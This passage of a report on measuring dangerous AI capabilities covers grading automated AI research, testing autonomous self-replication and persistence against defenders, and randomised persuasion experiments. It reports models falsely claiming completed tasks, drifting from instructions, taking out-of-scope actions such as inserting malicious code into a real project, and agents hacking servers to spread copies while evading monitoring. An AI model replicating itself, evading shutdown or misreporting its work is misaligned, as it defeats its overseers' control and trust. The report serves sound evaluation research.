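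The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what they can do. Anthropic says many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code, though they don't all agree.

### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a list of specific requirements that a grader marks as met or unmet. For an experiment, it could include "the test data are separate from the training data" and "both methods use the same amount of computing". A language model can check each requirement, including some that are hard to express as a program.

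*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models grade work against a rubric. The tasks came from investment banking, but like AI research tasks, they produce several connected files that a grader has to open and compare. Two bankers independently judged each of 2,464 requirements from 24 tasks. They agreed 92.1% of the time and disagreed on about 195 requirements. A senior reviewer settled the final verdicts.

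The researchers' own verifier, Gandalf, is an AI agent that opens the files and decides which checks to run. They measured how well it found unmet requirements using F1, which combines the share of unmet requirements that the verifier finds with the share of its objections that are correct. Gandalf scored 0.864 with a relatively cheap model. The best competing verifier scored 0.852 and cost five times as much.

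If Gandalf found 86.4% of the unmet requirements, an experiment with one serious error would still pass about one time in seven. That error rate may be low enough to compare the average scores of two models, but not to confirm a rare success among thousands of attempts.

Rubrics also take expert time to write. These had a median of 104 requirements per task, and an expert had to know what good work looked like before writing them. A model that uses a better approach than the expert's might fail requirements that no longer apply.

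### Choosing and interpreting questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question from a research paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders knew the question very well.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it was prepared for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate funds for GPUs and full internet access.

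The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU systems and running hundreds of experiments, with only a few human interventions, mostly about logistics. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Before the results, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

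The data paper shows why a program could not have graded this work. The agent tried six approaches, abandoned all of them within 14 hours and concluded that no approach of this kind could work. It then spent most of its remaining time strengthening that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent had supplied a script that reproduced every result in the paper, but the conclusion would not follow even if every number were correct.

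Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring problems in the agents' logs:

- They misjudged what publishable research requires.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning experiments.
- They didn't return to the start when an approach failed.
- They used their time and money poorly, leaving more than half of the model budget unspent.
- They gradually stopped following instructions, such as the limit on the paper's length.

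A repeat of the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's own coding tool, had most of the same problems, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

This is strong evidence about two papers but weak evidence about AI research in general. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, neither paper was close to acceptance, and the graders' objections were specific enough for other experts to assess.

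Ordinary peer review would avoid some of these biases, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

AI reviewers are cheaper than human experts. The agents' internal reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts.

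Anthropic has tried to score research judgement using hindsight. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but it had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out because nobody had tried it.

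A shadow evaluation is expensive because people who have already answered the research question must spend days grading each paper. It also becomes less reliable as the agent improves. The graders could recognise work much worse than their own, but if an agent reached a different conclusion with better reasoning, they might need weeks to find out which conclusion was right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes many tasks that are similarly hard to grade. It warns that automated research could look convincing while containing errors that both humans and AI systems miss, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

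### Why no task can measure a twofold acceleration

Developers want to know whether AI has doubled the overall speed of their research, and whether the faster pace lasts. At that pace, they would have half as much time to prepare safeguards for each new capability. A task score can't measure the overall speedup, because a task is only one part of the research.

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

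overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did half of the work 52 times as fast, research as a whole would go only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Doing two thirds of the work 4 times as fast would have a slightly larger effect, exactly doubling the pace. An evaluator can use a task to measure how much AI speeds up the work it does (s), but the share of all the work that this covers (p) depends on how a company spends its time.

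The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work. If experiments become easier to run, researchers may run many more of them, some of which may be worthless. New delays can also appear. Anthropic says that its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

The claim that AI makes a company's research twice as fast compares its progress with what would have happened without AI, which the company can't observe. A doubling in the rate of progress wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because the company might also have bought more chips or hired more people. It could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI. But research projects vary greatly in length, so it would need many of them, and half its teams would have to work without AI for months.

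Companies instead ask their staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and extra output is not the same as faster progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

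METR (2026) reviewed an earlier version of this argument, from Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the argument didn't account for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. By the formula above, research could double in speed while people still did a third of the work at their old pace.

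A sustained acceleration also takes time to observe. If a developer needs six months of data to confirm that research is moving at double speed, it will have been moving that fast for six months by then.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

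Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large portions of a task under close direction. None of the areas measured had reached AL5.

The index covers real work, including choosing and interpreting questions, which most benchmarks leave out, so it usefully complements task scores. But it measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also tripled the speed of the collaborative work, research could go more than twice as fast, but the index would still be 26%.

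The ratings are also hard to check. Anthropic's own models produced them, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Developers have no standard method for making such ratings, so another company's 26% might mean something different. A model that overestimated Claude's contribution by the same amount each month could still show the trend correctly. But if Anthropic replaced it with a newer model that gave higher ratings, the index could rise without any change in the work.

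Outside evaluators could check the model's ratings by rating a random sample of the work themselves and comparing the results. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. To estimate how much AI sped up the work, they would also need to know how long the same work would have taken without AI, which the records don't include.

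## Can a test confirm that an AI can copy itself and keep running?

Autonomous replication looks easier to test than AI research, because it produces something concrete: a second copy of the model, running on another machine. But a copy that runs for an hour in a laboratory isn't much of a threat. To become one, an AI has to complete a chain of four steps:

1. Obtain resources: get hold of money or computers.
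2. Move the model: copy its weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, to another machine.
3. Start a working copy: install the software that runs the model and lets it use tools.
4. Persist: keep the copies running while people try to shut them down.

A person could also start this by stealing a model, or downloading a free one, and telling it to spread.

A program can check part of each step, but the evaluator usually has to simulate the rest:

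| Step | What a program can check | What the evaluator has to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain resources | The account has money in it, or the rented machine is on | Cloud providers, payments, identity checks, customers |
| Move the model | The files on the second machine match the originals | The security around a real developer's weights |
| Start a working copy | The copy answers a new question | Very little |
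| Persist | The copy still answers today | Providers, security teams and police, over months |

An evaluator can't send a forged identity document to a real bank, so the test uses a simulation of the bank's identity check. If the simulation accepts the document, the scoring program correctly records a pass, but a real bank might have rejected it.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests the steps separately. It has 20 families of tasks, with 65 tasks by the institute's main count. In one family, the model signs up for a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to copy weights to a different server despite security measures of varying strength. In a third, it has to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same.

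In one of the persistence tasks, a model must follow a fixed specification to build a system for controlling a network of machines. This tests whether the model can build something a long-lived network would need, but not whether the network would last.

The institute tested seven models and measured their "pass@10" scores, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest version of each. Pass@10 is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of single attempts reaches 50% (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5). It is reasonable for finding out whether a model can do a task at all, but a rogue agent might not get ten attempts if the first failure makes a provider close its account.

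Every model failed the identity check, although some persuaded simulated people to give them money. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, which an automatic check catches. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, so their failures didn't show a lack of ability. The automatic check gives the same result for refusal and inability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Both did best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to start copies and keep access to the machines. The institute cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

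The UK AI Security Institute argues that, under its threat model, an AI that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate. It doesn't claim that an AI that passes every task could complete the whole chain. The argument is useful for safety, but it covers only the routes that the institute considered. An AI that fails the identity check might have a human accomplice who opens the account, or it might break into a server instead of renting one.

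### The claim that models had already replicated

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had copied themselves. The systems ran on freely available models from Meta and Alibaba that were weaker than the best models at the time. The paper warned that AIs might eventually "form an AI species" and collude against people.

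Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a later model in this line of work succeeded 70% of the time, but that the agent had direct access to the target machine. Anyone with the model's files and permission to use a suitable machine can copy a model by moving some large files and starting a program, as system administrators routinely do. The result was worth knowing, but it is little evidence of whether an AI could get or keep a machine against the owner's wishes.

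In a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan's group argued that other evaluators had tested only subtasks, while its own test covered replication from end to end. This is a fair criticism of benchmarks like RepliBench, because a model might pass each part and still fail to join them together. But the group's test also left steps out, since it began after the agent had a machine and stopped once the copy was running.

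In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the follow-up paper as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. Because these conflict, their overall verdict was "speculative". The two results are mostly compatible, though, because a model that can copy itself onto a machine it controls may still be unable to rent one. Uuk and colleagues also point out that neither study showed replication continuing past realistic obstacles.

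### Asking the copy a question

Confirming that a copy works is cheap, and an evaluator can make the check very sound:

1. Before the test, the evaluator confirms that the second machine doesn't hold the model and records a cryptographic hash of the original weights.
2. After the attempt, the evaluator disconnects the original, so that the second machine can't pass questions back to it.
3. From a third machine, the evaluator sends a fresh question, as in a challenge-response check.
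4. The evaluator compares the hash of the weights on the second machine with the original hash, in case a smaller model is giving the answers.

The check takes minutes and needs no expert. Its last step could reject a real copy if the AI had compressed the weights to fit a smaller machine. In that case, the evaluator could instead ask the original and the copy the same long list of questions and compare their answers.

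Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, used a simple version of this check. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Runs | Weights copied | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 2 (6%) |
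| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 (86%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 (19%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 (56%) | 16 (33%) |

If the researchers had checked only that the files arrived, Opus 4.5 would have scored 86% instead of 16%, and its successor would have scored only slightly higher.

The Claude results aren't strictly self-replication. The agent couldn't reach Claude's weights, which are on Anthropic's servers, so it installed a copy of Qwen, a free model from Alibaba, instead. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It got one instruction at the start and no human help after that, and each copy attacked the next machine.

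This is much stronger evidence than Pan and colleagues had, because the agents had to gain access themselves. But the researchers designed the servers to be easy to break into, left out normal defences and told the agents where to find their targets. Each server also had the GPUs the model needed, which few machines on the internet have.

In October 2026, Anthropic studied whether models could spread between cheaper devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it when Anthropic removed some of the security steps, but they needed separate computing infrastructure, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. They were apparently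 too large to run on the devices they were spreading to. Anthropic roughly projected that small models would close this gap by the end of 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy used to list self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI used to track it when deciding on releases. Air and colleagues report that neither company's policy now treats it this way.

### Why persistence is different

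METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model concerns agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent has to pay for computers or take them, and replace the ones it loses. A program can easily check whether a copy is running now, but the threat depends on whether any copies will still be running in six months.

A short trial is weak evidence that an AI's copies can keep running for a long time. Suppose an evaluator runs ten copies for 30 days, a total of 300 days of operation, and the defenders find none of them. If the defenders had a 1% chance of finding each copy each day, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At the same rate, only about 16% of copies would last six months (0.99^180 ≈ 0.16).

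Running 100 copies at once wouldn't fix this, because the calculation assumes that each copy survives independently of the others. In practice, defenders who find one copy learn what to look for and may find the others the same week.

The copies can survive as a group, even if each one is short-lived, as long as they each set up at least one successor on average before someone shuts them down. In the Palisade experiments, copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that needed an hour per copy could make 240 in that time if it had somewhere to put them, so speed is unlikely to be the main limit. The researchers think the hardest part would be finding enough machines with suitable chips and weak security, which they didn't test. Detection may also take less than 10 days, because a company that knew an AI was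 spreading would probably look for it much harder than for an ordinary intrusion.

An agent that rents its machines has to earn money. The smaller Qwen models run on one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents could soon pay for their own operation. An evaluator could test honest earnings by letting a closely supervised agent do real paid work, but could not responsibly test how much it would earn from fraud. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that researchers still see getting and paying for servers as a significant obstacle.

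The most realistic test would release an agent on the open internet and see how long it lasted, but a success could be impossible to undo. Even tests with a much narrower purpose have gone wrong. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs of cyber tests with internet access and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Uuk and colleagues conclude that for the most dangerous capabilities, responsible research may never be able to produce evidence that applies well to the real world.

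Evaluators can simulate some of the opposition an AI would face. Liu and colleagues put agents in an environment where an automated process periodically scales down their services to reclaim computing power. A test like this can include many shutdowns, failed payments and expired passwords in a single day. But an automated process that follows set rules doesn't simulate a security team, which will try something else if it loses track of an intruder.

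Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in systems already set up to run powerful models, such as those inside an AI company. There, an AI wouldn't have to obtain computers. It would only have to start extra copies and avoid the company's monitoring. METR seems to take this possibility seriously. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes its expectation that the "plausible robustness of rogue deployments" will increase substantially within months. This case is also easier to test, because a company can build a realistic copy of its systems and have its security staff defend it.

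### What "above expert" would mean

A skilled engineer can rent a server, copy a model to it and start the model in an afternoon. Replication is hard because the AI has to keep doing ordinary tasks like these for a long time while people try to stop it. Making the tasks more intricate wouldn't make them much more relevant, because replication doesn't require the kind of insight needed to settle an unsolved conjecture.

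Criminal groups have kept networks of hijacked computers running for years while police and security companies tried to shut them down. An AI only as good as these groups would already be dangerous, so developers have good reason to act well before a model passes a test that requires more skill than human experts have.

If evaluators still wanted a test above expert level, they could have people work against the model. For example, the model might have to keep a copy running for a month on a closed network while a security team that knows the copy is there searches for it. As with a cyber range, evaluators could call the task above expert level only after skilled people had tried it and failed.

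The other way to make the test harder is to make it longer, but then grading it takes as long as attempting it. An evaluator has to wait nine months to learn whether a copy lasts nine months, whereas a program can check a hard proof about as quickly as an easy one. If an evaluator had started a nine-month test of Claude Opus 4 when it came out in May 2025, the test would have ended in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then, the success rate on Palisade's task had risen from 6% to 81%.

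## How is persuasion beyond the best humans measured?

An evaluator has to try a text on people to find out whether it persuades them. Checking that a copied model works is simpler, because the evaluator can ask it a question. The wording of a text can't prove that it will change anyone's mind, since the same argument can convince one reader, bore another and make a third more certain of the opposite view. Facts, stories and confident language may all help, but a text can contain all three without persuading anyone.

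### A randomised experiment as the verifier

One person changing their mind after talking to an AI is weak evidence that the AI persuaded them. Suppose someone rates their support for a policy at 40 out of 100, discusses it with an AI for ten minutes and then rates it at 50. The AI may have persuaded them, or they may have changed their rating because they spent ten minutes thinking about the question. Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the conversation.

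A randomised experiment gets round this by comparing groups:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to a conversation with the persuader or to a control conversation about something unrelated.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the other group's. The difference is the persuasive effect.

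Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference between them afterward is very unlikely unless the persuader caused it. By the usual statistical standard, an experiment on a persuader with no effect will still show an effect 5% of the time, and repeating the experiment catches most of these errors. The experiment can therefore be a reliable test of average effects, but it can't show whether a single conversation was persuasive or which people changed their minds because of the AI. It is also expensive, because checking the effect of a message that a model wrote in seconds can take hundreds or thousands of people.

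### AI against expert persuaders

Early comparisons found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages written by models and by people, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). In *This House Debates AI*, an older Meta model won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged who debated better in each debate, which does not measure whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

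*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with newer models and stronger opponents. The 6,923 participants, recruited online, held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy proposals, and participants rated their attitude to the proposal on a 100-point scale before and after.

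The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts had time to research the issues and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points more than the control conversations did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5), and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5).

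In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have said at important moments. In the same experiment, some participants talked to an AI that had to write messages about as short and as slow as a debater's:

| Persuader | Words per message | Wait for each message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
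|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did about as well as the coached debaters, which suggests that AI's advantage comes mainly from saying more. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction also changed the length and timing of the messages, so the result doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible.

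Participants might also move a slider to please the researchers, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6), while AI increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). The difference was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). By the central estimates, AI was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference because the interval for the canvassers' effect is wide relative to its size.

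These results cover typed conversations between strangers. The website prevented human persuaders from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they may have slowed the experts down, and speed seems to be a large part of AI's advantage.

### What makes AI persuasive

In the three policy experiments, the researchers instructed the models to rely on facts and evidence. This strategy had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. They randomly varied the model, its instructions and what it knew about the participant, which let them estimate how much each contributed:

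| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.5 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

Two strategies from psychology, appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, were less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

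The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an automatic fact-checker whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In 500 conversations chosen for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

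False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. A persuasion score doesn't measure whether a model persuaded people honestly, so evaluators need to check the claims separately.

### How many people an experiment needs

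The formula for the number of training runs needed to detect a small gain also gives the number of people needed in each group. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level requires:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450

Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number to 9,800.

In the 2026 experiments, participants earned about £12 an hour and the median policy conversation took 14 minutes, which comes to about £2.80 per person. The table uses this figure for two groups. The figure excludes questionnaire time and the recruitment website's fees, so the real cost would be higher.

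| Difference to detect | People per group | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | about 270 | about £1,500 |
| 2 points | about 2,450 | about £13,700 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 | about £55,000 |

Expert persuaders cost much more than participants. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so 2,450 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £80,000, even if they never had to wait for a partner. But AI's lead over the experts is about 6 points, which is large enough to detect with 270 conversations, and those would cost less than £9,000.

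Evaluators can save money by adjusting for each participant's starting rating, as both sets of experiments did. If starting and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 2-point difference would take only 36% as many people, or about 880 per group. Any large AI company can afford to pay participants, but the experiment takes far longer than running a program, and the company has to repeat it for each new model.

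### Language models as judges

A language model could judge in seconds whether an argument is persuasive, and an evaluator could run it thousands of times. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well this works using replies from an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and eight models judged every reply separately.

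The models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so a panel of models would probably repeat the same mistakes. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new.

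However, predicting whether one stranger will change their mind is hard for anybody, and an evaluator may only need to know which of two arguments is stronger on average. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) used the same kind of forum data and found that a model judge usually scored replies that changed someone's mind above those that didn't. This test is easier because the judge doesn't have to decide how high a score counts as success.

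The strongest evidence that a model can predict persuasion comes from the 2025 experiments, though the model needed tens of thousands of human results to learn to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations for which they had measured the change in people's attitudes. At each turn of a conversation, it then chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive with real people, but models with the AI companies' own training only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

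Automatic tests can also disagree about which models are persuasive. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. The tests score a model with a judge, a formula or another model that plays the person to be persuaded. Eight of the tests gave consistent results when repeated, and the average rank correlation between any two of those eight was 0.25. Among the five most advanced models it was zero, so the choice of test could largely determine which of them looked most dangerous.

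Part of the disagreement comes from counting refusals as failures to persuade. In one test, a model has to convince another model of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of arguing for it in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, though it may have argued mainly for the easier claims. Its low overall score therefore doesn't show that it was bad at persuading.

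### Simulated participants

An evaluator can ask a model to play a participant instead of giving a verdict, then analyse its answers as if they came from a person. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this on individuals in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics before and after reading online comments. Six models then simulated each person from their demographic details, personality and starting opinion.

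Five of the six models showed no clear overall bias in predicting final opinions. But the opinions they simulated changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts. When Pohl and colleagues had the models rank the comments by how convincing they were, the rankings had almost no correlation with people's. When the models had to estimate participants' starting opinions from demographic and personality details, all six got the final opinions significantly wrong, so an evaluator would still have to survey real people before simulating them.

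In a persuasion test, the average effect matters more than any individual's answer, and errors about individuals can cancel out in the average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that an earlier project had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real average effects (roughly 0.85 to 0.94).

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size, though. If a simulation predicted effects of 4, 8 and 12 points when the real effects were 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be perfect but every prediction would be double the real effect. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a milder version of this problem, in which simulated participants reproduced the direction of several effects but the sizes varied between models.

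Simulations are also hardest to trust above expert level. If a new model argues in a way that no person or earlier AI has tried, evaluators have no human results to check whether the simulated participants respond as people would. They can still use simulations to discard weak instructions or arguments cheaply, then test the best ones on people.

### What experiments leave out

An experiment that measures attitudes immediately after a conversation can greatly overstate the lasting change. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 answered. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half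 months later. But each participant had held at most a few conversations, and nobody has run a comparable test of an AI that people talk to every day for a year.

A real influence campaign also has to reach people and keep their attention. Researchers paid participants to discuss policy for 14 minutes, and most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to do so for free. But a campaign can choose its targets, try thousands of messages and imitate people's friends. Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, where they had a short statement of the participant's opinion and a few facts such as age and party. It could help a campaign much more if the campaign had access to years of someone's private messages.

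An AI could also do great harm by persuading one person, such as an engineer who controls access to a company's models. The average effect on thousands of strangers is a poor measure of this risk. If an argument moved one person in 1,000 by the full 100 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.1 points. By the formula above, detecting that would take 980,000 people per group. Counting how many people take some drastic action would work much better, since a group of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible person. But the evaluator would need a drastic action that is safe to ask for.

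Researchers can't ethically try to talk participants into hurting themselves, joining a violent group or giving away their savings, because a successful test would cause the harm it was meant to measure. They have to use proxies such as a £1 donation, and we don't know whether the model that raises the most donations would also be best at persuading someone to give away their savings. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

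Evaluators can test harmful persuasion on simulated victims. In MakeMePay, an OpenAI test, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model. But Dementaviciute and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every attempt, so its score showed little about how well it could defraud anyone. Developers still need a way to assess this risk, because companies with the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

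### After the best humans lose

An experiment can rank an AI above every human persuader in it, even if nobody understands why the AI's arguments work, because the ranking is based on participants' ratings or donations. Persuasion can therefore be measured above expert level, as chess skill can be through matches. This measurement is much better grounded than a judge's opinion of the text.

But the strength of the claim depends on how persuasive the human comparison is. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds from an earlier study as its human comparison on the minimum wage. An AI that beats the advertisement may be benefiting from the conversational format, since the 2025 experiments found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.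 Debaters and canvassers who can also hold a conversation are a much fairer comparison, but experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might be even more persuasive.

Once a model has beaten the best available humans, evaluators can still measure its effect against the control group. The scale has a limit, because someone who starts at 70 out of 100 can rise by only 30 points and nobody can give more than £1 of a £1 bonus. Points are also hard to compare between experiments with different issues and participants. The 500 conversations chosen for the most persuasive combinations in 2025 had an effect of 15.9 points and newer models averaged 13.9 in 2026, but this doesn't show that AI became less persuasive. To measure progress, an evaluator has to include an old model in the new experiment.

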